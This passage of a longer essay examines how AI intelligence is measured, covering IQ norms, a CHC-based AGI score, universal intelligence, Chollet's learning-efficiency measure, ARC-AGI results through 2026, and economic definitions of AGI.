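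A system that started at an IQ of 100 and gained one standard deviation, or 15 points, a year would reach 205 after seven years. On a bell curve, about one person in 780 billion would score that high, and far fewer people than that have ever lived. The scale stops being informative well before 205. The WAIS-5's norm group had 2,020 people, and only about one person in a group that size should score above 149. An IQ higher than that no longer describes a position among people who have been tested.

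A norm group of machines would not help. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo consider the idea of an average machine ridiculous, because a program can behave in any way its makers can code. Suppose the norm group were all the AI models on the market, and they averaged 60 marks out of 100 with a standard deviation of 10. A model with 80 marks would have an IQ of 130. If the average rose to 75 the next year, the same model's IQ would fall to 107.5. A company could also raise its best model's IQ by releasing many bad models.

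The remaining option is to compare a machine's score with human norms. In Scientific American's *I Gave ChatGPT an IQ Test. Here's What I Discovered*, the tester copied questions from the third edition of the Wechsler adult test into the chatbot. Five of the test's eleven subtests are non-verbal, so a program that handles only text can't earn a full IQ score. Even if a program completed every subtest, its score would be an IQ only if the test measured the same abilities in the program as in the people whose results set the norms.

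Russell Warne, who found g in 31 non-Western countries and works for a company that sells an intelligence test, also rejects machine IQs. His reason, given in *The IQ of Artificial Intelligence* (Warne, 2025), is that AI predicts patterns in language without understanding concepts. Many researchers would dispute that, but the problem with the norms remains even if AI understands everything it reads.

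### A test of ten abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, October 2025) is a more systematic attempt to use human testing. It defines AGI as AI that at least equals "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". The paper takes its list of abilities from CHC theory, and its 33 authors include the psychologist Kevin McGrew, who worked with both Horn and Carroll. Ten broad abilities each contribute up to 10 points, and a total of 100 means AGI.

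| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Describe the end of the Cold War | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a problem in calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out an unstated sorting rule from feedback | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put a list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
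| Long-term memory storage | Recall the topic of yesterday's conversation | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; avoid making up facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the way to the centre of a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say whether "tref" and "gref" rhyme | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Draw as many circles as possible in 20 seconds | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

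The total is the share of the set tasks that a system can do, so unlike an IQ, it doesn't depend on how other people or machines perform. A total of 100 is harder to reach than the definition suggests. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that it represents someone who has mastered everything on the list, which most people with a degree have not.

The framework describes tasks and gives examples, but it has no fixed set of questions. Anyone can grade a system by hand, using the best tests available at the time. This makes the score harder to cheat and slower to go out of date. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that it also makes the score less reliable, because two graders may reach different totals for the same system.

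A standard that covers all ten abilities is much stricter than one that counts successes. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to test the claim that AI is already AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. Of the several families of definition it considered, only those based on task performance supported the claim. Under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, outperforming people at many tasks doesn't make up for being unable to remember anything from one day to the next.

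The published scores are now too old to show how close AI is to this standard. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' project website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra that September, and its president, Greg Brockman, said he thought AGI was here. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) then compared the model's results with the tests that researchers had proposed, and found that nobody had directly evaluated the model on several of the proposed dimensions.

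Some of the progress since GPT-5 could not raise the score. GPT-5 already had all 10 points for mathematics, so GPT-6 Astra could not gain any by getting 97.6% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics. The cap is consistent with a definition of human-level AI, but it also means that a system could make discoveries no mathematician has managed and still stay at 57.

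### What the adult learned at school

The history questions cover the main goals of the Congress of Vienna in 1815 and the aims of the American civil rights movement in the 1950s. One culture question is "Who is the president of the United States?" One mathematics problem is to find the k for which the integral of kxe^(−2x) from zero to infinity equals 1. Someone with an excellent education in Indonesia might know far more about Dutch colonial rule than about the Congress of Vienna, and many highly educated lawyers have never studied calculus.

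The headings under general knowledge closely match the courses in Advanced Placement, a programme of college-level classes in American high schools, so the "well-educated adult" is largely someone who did well at an ambitious American school. The headings include microeconomics, macroeconomics, comparative government, and European, US, world and art history. The reference list also includes sample questions from the programme's calculus exams.

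Hendrycks and colleagues admit that their examples are specific to English and "not culturally agnostic", and that the knowledge questions cover only some subjects. They suggest adapting the tasks to other languages and cultures. The tasks depend to some extent on a particular society by design, as crystallized knowledge does in CHC theory.

Questions like these put people with a different schooling at a disadvantage, but they are easy for a language model, which is trained on text about nearly every subject. GPT-5 got 29 of the 30 points for the three abilities closest to schoolwork: general knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics. It got only 28 of the 70 points for the other seven abilities.

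Counting schoolwork as three abilities therefore affects the score a good deal. Merging the three into one and weighting the resulting eight abilities equally would make GPT-5's score the average of 97, 70, 40, 0, 40, 40, 60 and 30, or about 47 instead of 57. Neither count is obviously wrong, since versions of CHC theory differ in how many broad abilities they list.

### Weights that reverse a ranking

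GPT-5 did at least as well as GPT-4 on all ten abilities, so no choice of weights could put GPT-4 ahead. When each system does better than the other on some abilities, the ranking can depend on the weights. For example, system A might score 90% on each of the three school-related abilities and 40% on each of the others, while system B scores 50% on each of the school-related abilities and 60% on each of the others.

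| | School-related abilities | Other abilities | Total if schoolwork counts for 30% | Total if schoolwork counts for 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 90% | 40% | 55% | 60% |
| System B | 50% | 60% | 57% | 56% |

With Hendrycks and colleagues' equal weights, schoolwork counts for 30% of the total score, and B scores higher than A. If schoolwork counted for 40%, A would score higher, even though neither system had changed. They would tie if it counted for exactly a third, only slightly more than it does now.

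Hendrycks and colleagues weighted the ten abilities equally to prioritize breadth, but say that other weights could be reasonable. The weights within each ability are just as debatable. For example, a skill tested by drawing circles with a mouse is worth 1 point, while history, calculus and deduction are worth 2 points each. Hendrycks and colleagues also warn that a system could score 90 and still be severely limited by having no long-term memory. They therefore sensibly recommend reporting the ten separate results along with the total, although a single figure such as 57% is easier to publicize.

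### Whether the score means the same thing for a machine

A few fairy-tale names were enough to violate measurement invariance between two groups of Dutch seven-year-olds, who have much more in common with each other than a person has with a language model.

The most familiar problem is that test questions can get into a model's training data. Suppose two systems can each solve 60% of new questions, but one has memorized the answers to 25 of a test's 100 questions. It will score 25 + 0.6 × 75 = 70, and the other will score 60, though they are equally able. People also learn answers in advance, but they can't memorize material on the scale of a model's training data, which can include a large part of the internet.

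Hendrycks and colleagues advise graders to reword questions or use similar ones and check whether the score drops. Researchers at Apple ran a similar test with simple mathematics problems. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* reports that several models did dramatically worse when the problems contained irrelevant information. Newer models may do better, but for the models in that study, a high score on the original problems was not good evidence that they could solve slightly different ones.

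A machine can also reach the same answer in a different way than a person does. Repeating a list of digits backwards is hard for a person, who has to hold the digits in mind. A language model can look back at the whole list in its input, so the task no longer measures what it was designed to measure. A model with no long-term memory can also seem to have one if its developers feed it a transcript of everything that has happened so far. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions", and argue that this one takes a lot of computation and fails when a task requires weeks of accumulated experience.

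People will disagree about whether a workaround should count. A man with amnesia who keeps a careful diary can tell you what he did yesterday. A neurologist would still say his memory is damaged, but an employer might not care. The CHC approach matches the neurologist's view, because it is meant to measure the ability behind the answer. This is reasonable if the ability predicts how a system will do on other tasks, but less so if the workaround keeps working.

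The comparison between people and machines is weakest for prediction, because abilities that go together in people can occur separately in machines. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo point out that completing a series has a high g loading in people, yet simple programs do it well. Reading distorted letters probably has a very low g loading, yet it was difficult for computers at the time. The blog post *contra alexander on the bitter lesson and iq* offers a plausible reason. Nearly all people have working vision, long-term memory and language, so they differ mostly in how well these work, whereas an AI system may lack some of them entirely.

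AI models' scores on different tests correlate strongly, but those tests mostly cover what the models were built to do. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues that an excellent IQ test result therefore can't justify assuming that a system has broad abilities. By the same reasoning, a ridiculous mistake on an easy question doesn't prove that the system lacks them.

*From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026), however, cites research on tasks such as addition and anagrams in which people and AI systems tended to fail on the same items, once the researchers had a good measure of difficulty. This suggests that what makes an item difficult is partly the same for both. It isn't enough to show invariance, because two groups can find the same questions hard and one can still score higher at the same level of ability.

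### The case for using human tests anyway

The idea of giving AI human intelligence tests is almost as old as AI. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Psychometrics*, trace it to Thomas Evans, who in 1964 wrote a program that solved geometric analogies from intelligence tests, and to Allen Newell, who suggested in 1973 that AI should take whole tests such as the Wechsler adult scale. A whole test is much harder to pass with a single trick than one type of problem. Even Dowe and Hernández-Orallo wrote in 2012 that some human IQ tests were much better than any test AI researchers had devised.

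Hendrycks and colleagues argue that people are the only known example of general intelligence, so a list of human abilities is the natural starting point. Psychologists have spent more than a century finding out which abilities are distinct. A developer who wrote a list from scratch would probably include whatever AI was already good at and forget things that people do without noticing, such as remembering a colleague's name. Using the human list revealed a serious weakness in a model that had full marks in mathematics but scored zero for long-term memory.

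A low score is often easier to interpret than a high one. If a system can't say what someone told it yesterday, that failure shows a limitation, whatever the reason, while a high score might come from memorized answers or a shortcut. But low scores can mislead too. Pencil-and-paper tests, for example, underestimated children who made toy cars from wire. A tester should therefore try several versions of a task before concluding that a machine lacks the ability.

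Li and colleagues argue that AI models are too complicated to understand from the inside, so researchers should study them from the outside, as psychologists study people. They gave four models, all now old, a questionnaire about online shopping and found that the answers mostly passed the usual statistical checks of validity. For example, answers to questions meant to measure the same attitude were generally consistent.

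The result shows that a test can pass the standard checks in a machine even when the quality it is supposed to measure isn't there. One item was "I will purchase products from Amazon next time I need them", and none of the models had ever bought anything. They had learned from human writing which opinions go together, so they could reproduce the pattern without having the opinions. The danger is smaller for tests of ability, since a model can't solve a hard new problem by sounding like someone who could.

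### Replacing the tests or recalibrating them

One response is to build tests that don't assume a human test-taker. In the 1990s, José Hernández-Orallo and a colleague devised series questions and calculated their difficulty mathematically instead of basing it on how many people got them right. The difficulty of a question was roughly the number of instructions in the shortest computer program that could generate the series. They used questions with difficulties from 7 to 14, because those below 7 looked trivial and those above 14 were very hard for people. Results on these questions correlated strongly with IQ scores.

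However, Sanghi and Dowe's small program did slightly better than people on these problems. Defining difficulty precisely had not prevented a narrow program from solving them. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo concluded that a test for an unknown machine must be universal, meaning that it must work for people, animals and machines of any kind. They accept that such a test would be less efficient, because a tester who knows nothing about the test-taker can't take any shortcuts.

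Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, also wants a standard that isn't based on humans, and criticizes the media for judging AI by IQ tests and college entrance exams. Chen defines intelligence as the ability to predict the future accurately and benefit from the predictions. This definition applies to any kind of agent, but someone still has to choose which predictions to test and what counts as a benefit.

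Romero and colleagues, who include Hernández-Orallo, instead keep people as the reference, but propose using the whole population of the world. Claims that AI has reached "human level" often rest on comparisons with whoever was easy to recruit, such as graduate students or online workers.

They begin with questions for which human results already exist, from international school assessments, open reasoning tests and a large British health study, among other sources. An AI model rates how much each question demands of 18 abilities and kinds of knowledge. A language model then estimates what share of all living people would answer it correctly, given the original sample's results and facts about the world's ages, schooling, health and languages. The difficulty level follows from that share, p:

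level = −log(p), using a base B

With a base of 10, a problem that one person in ten can solve is at level 1, and a problem that one in a hundred can solve is at level 2. Suppose 40% of the teenagers in a school assessment solve a problem, and the language model estimates that 20% of the world's population would. The problem's level is then 0.40 for the teenagers but 0.70 for humanity. Romero and colleagues estimate a separate base for each ability so that a level means the same on every scale.

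To check the method, they had the language model predict a whole sample's results from those of a subgroup, and the best version made only small errors. They also found that current AI ranks higher relative to people in knowledge than in other abilities, which is consistent with GPT-5's profile.

The check covers only people who took the tests, and most adults in poor countries have never taken anything like them. The language model's estimates for those adults could be badly wrong without anyone noticing. *Nobody is Doing AI Benchmarking Right* recommends collecting results from a representative sample of people, which would be slower and more expensive but would avoid using one AI system's estimates of human performance to grade another.

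Even with better data, researchers would still have to decide which people AI should match. Few people in the world can do calculus, so a system that can do it is far above the global average. Hendrycks and colleagues instead compare AI with a well-educated adult, who is expected to know calculus. Both comparisons are legitimate, but "human level" means something different in each.

### Value judgements in IQ tests and benchmarks

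Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li (2023) argue in *Making Intelligence* that choices like this are unavoidable, and that AI researchers could learn from the longer history of arguments about IQ. "Intelligent", like "healthy" or "open-minded", both describes and praises, so deciding which tasks count as intelligent also means deciding which abilities deserve praise.

Warne and Burningham tried to avoid the problem by studying g, which they treated as a matter of statistical observation. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li reply that this helps only at the most general level. Researchers still have to choose the broad and specific abilities beneath g, and those abilities make up AGI scores and benchmarks. The language benchmark SuperGLUE, for example, averages eight tasks into a single score for "general-purpose language understanding". HELM, a later benchmark, includes tasks chosen for their importance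 to society, such as detecting abusive text, and its makers explained the values behind the choice.

Psychologists defend the validity of IQ tests partly by showing that scores predict school results, jobs and health, which people care about. AI researchers similarly have to decide what performance outside the test a benchmark should predict. A benchmark that predicts success at writing software may not predict whether a system will give a frightened patient good advice.

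These arguments support a broader version of the value claim, in which the values need not be economic. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately left out specialized skills that employers pay for, but their list still reflects what one kind of school rewards. Values influence which questions a tester asks and how much each counts, but they don't determine the answers. For example, GPT-5 failed to store long-term memories, regardless of whether anyone thinks memory is important.

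Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li's last parallel is that measurements can help bring about what they measure. If a school gives low scorers worse teaching, they will probably do worse on the next test. In AI, popular benchmarks attract money and researchers to the methods that already do well on them, mainly neural networks, and other methods fall further behind. They note that nobody knows how well those other methods would perform with the same investment. An AGI score could have a similar effect. Developers who wanted to reach 100 would have a strong reason to work on long-term memory but none to work on physical skill, which the score leaves out.

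## Measures meant not to depend on learned skills

Developers can train towards any score whose contents they know in advance. Two proposals try to answer this training claim by not relying on a fixed list of human skills. The AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined a score that covers every task a computer could set, which they hoped would also escape the value claim. François Chollet, another AI researcher, proposed measuring how efficiently a system learns new tasks rather than how well it does familiar ones.

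### A score over every possible environment

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Legg and Hutter define intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that acts, and an environment responds to its actions with observations and rewards. In one example, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and gets a reward when it is right. It should always guess one if the coins are fair, but if they are biased, an intelligent agent will eventually notice and change its guess. Almost any game, puzzle or exam fits this pattern.

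The agent's universal intelligence is a weighted sum of how well it does in all environments:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- π is the agent, and Υ(π) is its universal intelligence.
- μ is an environment. The sum covers every environment that a computer program can describe, provided that the total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, from 0 to 1.
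- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. A 3-bit environment has a weight of 1/8, and each extra bit halves the weight.

There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. Intelligence tests already rely on this principle. The expected next number in the series 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, even though the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits those four numbers and gives 58 next.

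On this measure, the chess computer Deep Blue would score very low, because it can handle only chess, a fairly complex environment that therefore has a small weight. A crude learner that just remembers which actions have brought rewards would score higher. Legg and Hutter don't know how well people would do, and suggest that some learning algorithms might score nearly as well.

They argue that ordinary intelligence tests reflect their makers' culture and values, whereas their score is based on computation, which they consider more fundamental than any culture. Nobody can calculate this score exactly, because no program can find the shortest description of every environment. A tester could only sample some environments, as Legg and Veness (2011) set out to do in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*.

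The weights are also open to dispute. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet an agent's score depends almost entirely on the simpler ones. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects the appeal to Occam's razor altogether. Someone who cares about complicated environments, such as hospitals, has little reason to accept a score that gives them almost no weight.

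### How a change of machine reverses a ranking

A more technical problem is that the length of the shortest program depends on the computer that runs it. Legg and Hutter call this computer the reference machine, and choosing one is like choosing a programming language. Chess takes many lines of code in most languages, but a language could have a single short command for it. Chess would then count as simple, and Deep Blue's score would rise.

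Legg and Hutter knew this, but thought the problem was limited. Any general-purpose machine can run programs written for another if it has a translator, so switching machines adds at most the translator's length to any program. But the weights are powers of two, so a difference of only 2 bits changes a weight by a factor of four.

Suppose there are only three environments. One rewards an agent for repeating its last action, one for changing it, and one for copying the last symbol it saw. The shortest programs for these environments are 1, 2 and 3 bits long on machine 1, and 3, 2 and 1 bits long on machine 2.

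| | Repeat | Change | Copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A's expected reward | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Agent B's expected reward | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Weight on machine 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| Weight on machine 2 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

On machine 1, agent A scores 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.025 = 0.525 and agent B scores 0.2 + 0.15 + 0.1 = 0.45, so A is more intelligent. On machine 2, with both agents unchanged, A scores 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.3 and B scores 0.05 + 0.15 + 0.4 = 0.6, so B is more intelligent.

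*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that the reversal can be almost total. One of its constructions is an environment in which the agent's first action leads either to "heaven", with maximum reward forever, or to "hell", with no reward ever. Some machine gives this environment 99.9% of the weight. An agent that happens to start with the right action then scores above 0.999, and one that starts with the wrong action scores below 0.001, however well either does in other environments.

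The same trick works against AIXI, a theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score on its own reference machine but can score close to zero on another. Conversely, any agent that a computer could run, even one that does nothing, can score arbitrarily close to the maximum if the reference machine is chosen to suit it. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure, which Hutter helped invent, is "entirely subjective".

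These machines are contrived, and Leike and Hutter themselves call them unnatural. Legg and Hutter expected, perhaps correctly, that switching between simple machines would make little difference to highly capable agents. But nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural machine. One attempt failed for mathematical reasons. Another idea is to allow only machines with a short translator to some standard machine, but then someone has to choose the standard. The choice of reference machine therefore affects the test much as the makers' values affect an ordinary test, although it is harder to see whom the choice favours.

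The training claim also partly applies to this measure. Leike and Hutter note that an agent could do well by memorizing what AIXI would do for a certain number of initial steps, if later rewards count for little. The table of answers would be too large for this to be practical, but the example shows that the score depends on what an agent does, not on whether it worked out what to do or started with the answers.

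### Intelligence as efficient learning

Chollet makes that distinction central in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). A developer can "buy" skill at a known task by building in knowledge or by supplying unlimited practice, so he thinks skill alone is poor evidence of intelligence. What matters is how efficiently a system turns what it knows and experiences into new skills. In simplified form, each task contributes this much to a system's score:

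value × skill × generalization difficulty ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

Prior knowledge is the share of the solution that the system has at the start. Experience is the relevant new information it receives while learning, measured on the same scale. Generalization difficulty is high if what worked during practice isn't enough for the final test. The system's intelligence is the average contribution over a chosen scope of tasks.

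Suppose two systems reach the same skill at a task with a generalization difficulty of 0.6, and value and skill both count as 1. Each starts with a tenth of the solution, but the first needs 0.2 units of experience and the second needs 0.5. Their contributions are 0.6 ÷ (0.1 + 0.2) = 2 and 0.6 ÷ (0.1 + 0.5) = 1, so the first system is twice as intelligent on this task, although a test of skill alone would score them equally.

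Chollet makes the value claim openly. His formula includes the value of each task, and he calls the choice of scope "entirely subjective". He rejects Legg and Hutter's absolute scale because he thinks human intelligence is itself specialized. For example, people are good at finding a short route through a set of points on a map, but they do worse than a very simple rule at finding the longest route. He therefore wants to compare AI with people on tasks that matter to people.

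Like universal intelligence, Chollet's formula can't be calculated exactly and its results depend on a reference machine, because it defines difficulty, knowledge and experience by the lengths of shortest programs. He offers it as a guide to designing tests, and his own test uses a simpler score.

### An ARC puzzle and what it assumes

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), now called ARC-AGI, is a test made up of grid puzzles. Each puzzle has a few pairs of coloured grids, usually about three, and the second grid in each pair follows from the first by an unstated rule. For example, every first grid might contain several shapes and every second grid only the largest of them. The solver then gets a new first grid and has to draw the second, in this case by keeping only the largest shape. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026), grids can have up to 30 rows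 and 30 columns, cells have ten possible values, and the solver gets two attempts.

Teaching people the rules of matrix puzzles raises their scores, and Chollet tried to prevent this by giving every ARC puzzle a different rule. He made the first 1,000 by hand and kept 600 of them hidden, as *Abstraction and Analogy-Making in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) recounts. The puzzles use no words, arrows or pictures of familiar things. They are supposed to require only "core knowledge", a psychological theory's term for four sets of basic assumptions:

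- Objects hold together and continue to exist.
- Some things are agents that pursue goals.
- Small numbers can be compared, added and subtracted.
- Space has distances, directions, insides and outsides.

In 2019 Chollet described this knowledge as innate, though he accepted that psychologists had not established exactly what people are born with. The 2026 report instead says that children typically acquire it before the age of four and that all humans share it. The claims differ because if children acquire the knowledge by playing with objects, it is partly learned, even if nearly every child has the chance to learn it.

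Everyone quite plausibly has some version of these ideas, but ARC could still favour people who have been to school or played video games. A solver also has to treat a flat grid as a picture of objects and accept that someone has chosen an arbitrary rule for no practical purpose. The Kpelle adults who struggled to re-sort cards presumably understood objects and space too.

Two people tried the hidden puzzles in the first version of ARC-AGI and scored 97% and 98%. For the second version, ARC-AGI-2, between two and ten members of the public attempted each puzzle, and at least two solved every puzzle that the designers kept. These results show that ordinary people can solve the puzzles without special training, but not that most people can solve most of them, or how adults who never went to school would do. The public practice puzzles are meant to introduce the necessary ideas and may help such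 adults, as a few minutes of instruction helped the children in Tanzania.

### Scores on ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3

AI models were slow to master the first version, but they have since come close to full marks. ARC-AGI-2, which came out in early 2025 with harder puzzles in the same format, stayed hard for them for less than two years. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small games that have no instructions. The player has to explore, work out the goal and plan how to reach it.

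| Model and date | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | ARC-AGI-3, adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, May 2025 | 3% | | |
| Claude Opus 4.5, December 2025 | 37.6% | | |
| Leading models, March 2026 | | under 1% | |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | 95.8% | 70.3% | 100% |

The o3 score comes from the 2025 paper that introduced ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, published the result for Claude Opus 4.5. Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI* describes the early models' failure on ARC-AGI-3. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes ARC Prize's November figures for GPT-6.2 Astra.

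Contest entries improved almost as fast, though they have to run offline on limited hardware. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best hidden-test score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 24% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026. On ARC-AGI-3's standard setup, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 81.2%, ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra.

### What the setup changes

A language model needs a harness to play a game. The harness is the software that determines which tools the model can use and what information it keeps between requests, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares two harnesses. In the standard harness, the model chooses some notes to carry forward through the game. The provider adapter (the adapted setup in the table) also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations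 instead of cutting them off.

OpenAI had complained in July about the standard harness, on which its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8%. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* attributes the low score to the model losing its reasoning after every action. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes one game in which no leading model had got past the first level, but GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels when its reasoning was preserved.

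GPT-6 Astra's score depended more on whether its reasoning was kept than on how much reasoning it did. At the "low" effort setting, it scored 17.5% on the standard harness and 98.0% with the adapter. At the highest effort setting, it scored only 62.7% on the standard harness.

People who play these games remember what they were just thinking without writing it down, so the adapted score seems the fairer comparison with people. The standard score is better for comparing models from different companies. ARC Prize reports both, but thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games on the standard harness too.

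ARC Prize also compared how many actions people and the model needed. It tested about 500 members of the public and, for each level, took the median number of actions among those who finished it. With the adapter and maximum effort, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after AI could finish the games.

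The number of actions is a reasonable measure of experience within a game, but Chollet's formula also includes what the system knew beforehand. In his 2019 paper, he wrote that researchers shouldn't use a test based on core knowledge to compare people with AI systems that have more prior knowledge. Language models have more because of their training data. Adult players also bring decades of experience, but the result still doesn't show that GPT-6 Astra learns more efficiently than people by Chollet's full definition.

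OpenAI's president announced AGI, but ARC Prize did not. When it launched ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize warned that a full score would not be "proof of achieving AGI", and it repeated the warning with the results. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the same action in the same situation always has the same effect, which is rarely true of a job or a friendship.

### A general skill or preparation for the test

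The models may have acquired a general ability to work out unfamiliar rules. GPT-6 Astra's notes support this, since it invented a shorthand for each game's objects, controls and plans. In another setup, where it could also run code, its approach to one maze game looked much more like learning the game than recalling an answer. It began by writing a program to find its way, then added rules for combat and a model of the moving patrols, and checked its predictions against what happened.

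Faisal reports that ARC Prize's organizers see the same planning, memory and exploration in AI's recent mathematical results, including the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Nobody could have rehearsed that proof. However, in mathematics, as in the ARC games, a system can check whether it has succeeded. The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus, who found GPT-6 Astra impressive, expects it to have many more problems on open-ended tasks. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) says the key question is how robustly it can model new situations.

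The other possibility is that developers trained the models for a kind of test they knew about. Keeping the puzzles hidden stops a model from memorizing the answers, but a developer can still train it on huge numbers of similar puzzles. The 2025 contest winner relied heavily on artificially generated training data. Companies also have a reason to train for the test, since four leading laboratories reported ARC scores when they released models in 2025. Chollet and colleagues warn of this kind of overfitting, though they also think the newer models have shown some real fluid reasoning.

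There is also some direct evidence that some models had probably seen ARC data in training. People see the ten cell values as colours, and *ARC Prize 2025 refinement loops drive AI reasoning progress* (2025), a summary of ARC Prize's analysis, mentions models that used the right colours without being told which value was which. This doesn't show how much seeing the data helped them, since knowing the colours doesn't solve a puzzle.

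Small specialized programs can earn part of the score on the ARC-AGI tests without broad ability. Chollet and colleagues describe a network with 7 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) that scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes a program with no neural network, guided by built-in pattern detectors based on core knowledge, that solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. In 2026 a network with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, reached 35.69%.

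These programs resemble the 960-line program that passed IQ tests, but they still fail most of ARC-AGI-2. The top contest scores require much more than such programs. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system built around a general-purpose language model. The system scored 87.22 on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56 on ARC-AGI-3. Frieder did not train it on the test games, but he credits the scores to many design and training choices, several made for these contests. So even a high score on new games can depend a good deal on preparation for that type of game.

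Both readings are probably partly true. Preparation can explain some of the rise in ARC-AGI-2 scores, but it less convincingly explains how a model masters the rules of a hidden game in fewer moves than most people, unless the hidden games closely resemble ones it trained on. Outsiders can't check whether they do without knowing the training data.

Developers could test whether preparation explains the rise in ARC scores by training two copies of a model that differ only in whether the training includes ARC-like puzzles and games, then testing both on ARC and on very different, unfamiliar tasks. If the extra training raised only the ARC score, it would have taught skills specific to ARC. If it raised both scores, it would have taught something more general. If the copy without the extra training did just as well on ARC, preparation could not explain the rise.

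Researchers without access to a model's training can still check whether it understands the rules it seems to have found. *PotARCin* (2026) tests whether a model that solves an ARC puzzle can reuse the rule in closely related tasks. For example, if the rule is that only the largest shape survives, someone who understands it should also be able to spot a wrong answer or make up a new example. If a model produces the right grid but fails at these tasks, its score overstates what it has learned.

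Low initial scores on a new version of the test are partly a result of how ARC Prize chooses tasks, because it deliberately looks for ones that people find easy and current AI finds hard. ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4, which is about inventing new ideas, in early 2027. If scores collapse, that would be only limited evidence that the earlier gains were narrow, as it was when models scored under 1% on ARC-AGI-3. A fairer check would use new tasks designed without first looking at what AI gets wrong, and would from the first day let models keep their reasoning.

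## Measuring AI by economically valuable work

ARC Prize tries to keep learned skills out of its tests, but most paid work consists of learned skills. An employer who needs bookkeeping done has little reason to care whether an AI system worked out the method itself or learned it from training data. Some AI companies and researchers therefore measure AI by how much paid work it can do. They openly accept that their measures reflect what society values, because they choose skills that the economy rewards.

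OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". With this definition, OpenAI doesn't have to decide whether calculus or rhyming belongs to intelligence, because customers and employers have already put a price on each kind of work. But "most" could be measured by jobs or by wages. Suppose an economy has 60 workers who earn $30,000 a year and 40 who earn $80,000. An AI system that outperforms all the lower-paid workers and none of the others can do the work of 60% of the workforce, but that work accounts for only 36% of wages. The plural "systems" is also ambiguous, because a hundred specialized programs could meet the definition together even if none of them could do another's job.

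In December 2024 The Information reported that a 2023 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest early backer, tied AGI to systems that could generate about $100 billion in profit. This criterion is easier to check, but profit is a poor sign of ability. If a rival gave away an equally good model, OpenAI's profit could collapse without its own model getting any worse. In October 2025 the two companies announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI.

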